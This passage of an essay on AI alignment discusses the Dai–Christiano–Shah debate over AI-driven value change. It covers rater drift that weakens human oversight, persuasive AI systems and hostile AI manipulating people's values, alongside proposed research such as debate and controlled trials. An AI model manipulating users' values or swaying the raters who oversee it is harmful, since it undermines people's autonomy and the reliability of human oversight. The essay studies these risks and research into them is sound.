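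These results depend on the accuracy of the counts. Many of the 600 work on computer security, measuring what models can do, or other problems besides intent alignment. If only half work on intent alignment, the thresholds fall to 30 and 3. Critics of the count pointed out that it omits several Chinese groups and researchers outside organisations with an AI safety label. The count for value change has the same problem, since psychologists who test whether chatbots alter moral judgments may not belong to an AI safety organisation. If everyone who studies the effects of chatbots on attitudes is included, there may already be more than 60, though few have measured lasting changes in values.

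A modest shift would also require few people. Organisers of AI safety fellowships, which train new researchers, expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026. If 1 per cent went into research on value change, the field would gain 20 to 25 researchers in a year. The same calculation suggests that after two or three such years, research on value change would no longer rank higher under the formula, even if the two problems were equally tractable.

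Dai's request was also modest. He accepted that intent alignment needed people working on it, and mainly asked Christiano not to discourage others from studying value corruption by calling it less urgent. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities and said he would soften the post. He then decided that its wording did express his view, and the post still contains the phrase "much less urgent".

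Dai and Christiano also disagreed about whose problem it is. Christiano remarked that important versions of it would exist without AI, so it isn't really a problem about AI. Dai thought AI researchers had a responsibility for any problem that AI makes much worse or that a better design could reduce. Dai's view seems more practical for deciding who should do the work, because few people outside AI companies can change how an assistant asks Anna about her Sundays.

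### Whether the work can wait for aligned AI

A count of risks and researchers doesn't show which problems people should tackle first. Shah argued that intent alignment should come first. He expected a well-motivated AI system to realise easily that it should help people understand their values and do nothing drastic and irreversible until they did. Researchers could then leave much of the philosophy until they had better help.

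Dai agreed that the system would easily realise this, but thought that helping would be much harder. Companies train AI systems mostly on tasks that customers pay for and people can check, such as writing code. An assistant might sincerely try to help Anna think about family duty and still be bad at it.

Dai also questioned the idea of avoiding irreversible actions. No action is reversible in all its effects, so avoiding irreversible ones requires knowing which effects matter, and this depends on the values the system is still trying to learn. Dai gave the example of a negative utilitarian, someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Such a person might think he should spend everything he has on preventing humanity from colonising space, because more people could mean more suffering. By his values, every day he spends on anything else could do irreversible harm. A system that is only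 slightly uncertain about its user's values can avoid whatever would be drastic by any of the likely candidates, but if it is very uncertain, almost every action is drastic by some of them.

Christiano, by contrast, thought a full account of how to reflect well could wait, because nobody needs one until they sit down to reflect. He thought helping people avoid errors before then might be more urgent. He also wrote that understanding what corrupts people's values could matter in the meantime, because a lot of damage could occur before AI systems can do this research better than humans.

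Christiano's hopes for alignment depend partly on a process of correction. An assistant that knows roughly what its overseer wants will also know that she wants it to understand her better, so it will help her correct its mistakes. Christiano describes this as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that assistants with a wide range of initial mistakes will all move towards the overseer's preferences. But if those preferences have changed for the worse, the same process will lead the assistant towards the changed preferences. Christiano answered that real people under pressure may not be the best overseers, and that a system could instead accept correction from people in safe conditions.

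Dai later returned to the subject in *Morality is Scary* (December 2021) and *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (April 2022), both listed on *Human-AI Safety*, a LessWrong index page he helped edit. Christiano kept his narrower focus. In his December 2021 interview with AXRP, his typical bad case was an AI system whose goals conflict with humanity's, for instance because it pursues paperclips while humans want to flourish.

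The argument for waiting has become harder to defend since 2018, because people who give feedback to train new AI systems now also use existing ones every day. Suppose a company hires Ruth, who has let an AI assistant settle family quarrels for a year, to compare answers to moral questions. Her idea of a fair answer may come partly from the assistant. A model trained on her comparisons will then learn some of the assistant's standards, and the company will mistake them for independent human judgment.

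Christiano pointed out that humans play two roles in his approach to alignment. Some train and supervise the AI system, and others are the users whose wishes it serves. He said that to solve intent alignment at all, researchers have to deal with flaws in the trainers' judgment, both by training these people and by using them in ways that tolerate their remaining flaws. If AI systems are already influencing the trainers, then some research on value change is part of intent alignment, which is supposed to come first.

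How much of it can't wait is less clear. The measured effects of single conversations mostly fade, and no study has tested whether raters' moral standards move towards those of the assistants they use. Much oversight doesn't depend on anyone's values. If Ruth checks whether a program runs, a change in what she thinks she owes her sister doesn't affect her check. The objection is strongest for judgments about balance, fairness and harm. Companies could test it for those judgments quite cheaply by comparing raters who use assistants often with similar raters who hardly use them.

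Research on manipulation may also be too urgent to postpone. Shah was less optimistic about defending people's values against hostile AI systems, because the defender has to be very capable and can't take time to improve. But he thought this problem was less urgent because it lay further in the future. Dai asked why he expected it later. Their disagreement about timing was reasonable in 2018, but AI systems now out-persuade champion debaters in typed conversations, so Dai's doubt is now better supported, at least for influence over opinions.

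### The research that each view favours

If most harmful value change comes from misspecified objectives, companies should concentrate on better training signals, such as ratings users give after seeing the results of the advice. If people disagree mainly because they don't know how large the problem is, long-term trials are more useful. A trial that found no lasting change in values would count against the first step of Christiano's argument for concern, and one that found a large change would make his estimate hard to defend. Researchers can do both kinds of work without settling the metaethical question.

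Dai's view especially supports work on AI systems that are good at philosophy. He worries that several approaches to alignment will speed up the wrong kinds of progress, and he explains why with an analogy to the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. Near the bottom are problems whose solutions are quick to check, like a finished sudoku. A problem one level higher might be to determine whether some plan works against every possible objection. If philosophical progress resembles the higher levels, AI systems that learn from quick checks will invent new technologies, including new ways to influence people, long before they can help people judge those technologies.

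Christiano thought two existing research programmes might help. In factored cognition, people or AI systems break a hard question into small parts and answer each part separately. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. Dai found this reasonable but wanted researchers to try other ideas too. His argument suggests that researchers should check whether debate leads judges to the truth on questions with known answers before relying on it for ethics. If people are vulnerable to arguments that are wrong but persuasive, a judge may reward the better persuader.

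In *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, Dai (2019) describes several ways humanity might handle the philosophical problems that come with AI. At one extreme, people would learn a great deal of philosophy before advancing technology further. At the other, they would solve metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress, and program the answer into an AI that could then do philosophy for itself. Dai finds drawbacks in every option and regards none as an easy route to safety.

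Shah doubted that an AI system could do much better at ethics than people, who have worked on it for thousands of years without reaching agreement. Dai replied that this work has used only a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could support, and that a system needn't solve ethics completely to improve on human judgment. His own pessimism came from thinking that somebody would probably build dangerous AI before anyone had worked these ideas out.

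Some current work fits part of this agenda. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* lists a post by Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers that sets a goal of combining the strengths of people and machines (human-AI complementarity) to oversee AI systems. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested training AI systems to help users reflect on their values and consider the consequences for other people. He also suggested that humanity aim for a good "way station" instead of a utopia, because nobody yet knows what an ideal future looks like.

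An assistant that encourages reflection is also influencing its users. By Ammann's criterion, this would be acceptable if Anna could see what the assistant was doing and stop it. Researchers could compare such an assistant with one that only answers questions, to see whether encouraging reflection makes users better at explaining and criticising their own principles or merely leads them to agree with the assistant.

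Protected deliberation could also begin before brain copies exist. An AI company could pay a varied group of people to discuss moral questions for several months without using AI, then compare their judgments with those of its regular raters. A growing gap between the groups would be an early warning, although the company would still have to find out which group had changed and whether the change was for the worse.

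Christiano's second doubt is a reason to work on institutional design, because institutions can protect people who never think about drift. He suggested that the defaults chosen by makers of potentially manipulative products could influence how humanity's values develop. He also mentioned giving wise people more influence. Shah hoped that highly trained supervisors could teach AI systems to consider whether people are ready for a new technology before providing it. Dai thought that such power might corrupt the supervisors and doubted that any training could reliably prevent this.

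Defaults concentrate power less because users can change them. A company could have its assistant present both sides of a family quarrel before giving a verdict, and let Ruth switch this off. If the company introduced the default for a random half of its users, it could also learn whether people who see both sides keep judging for themselves.
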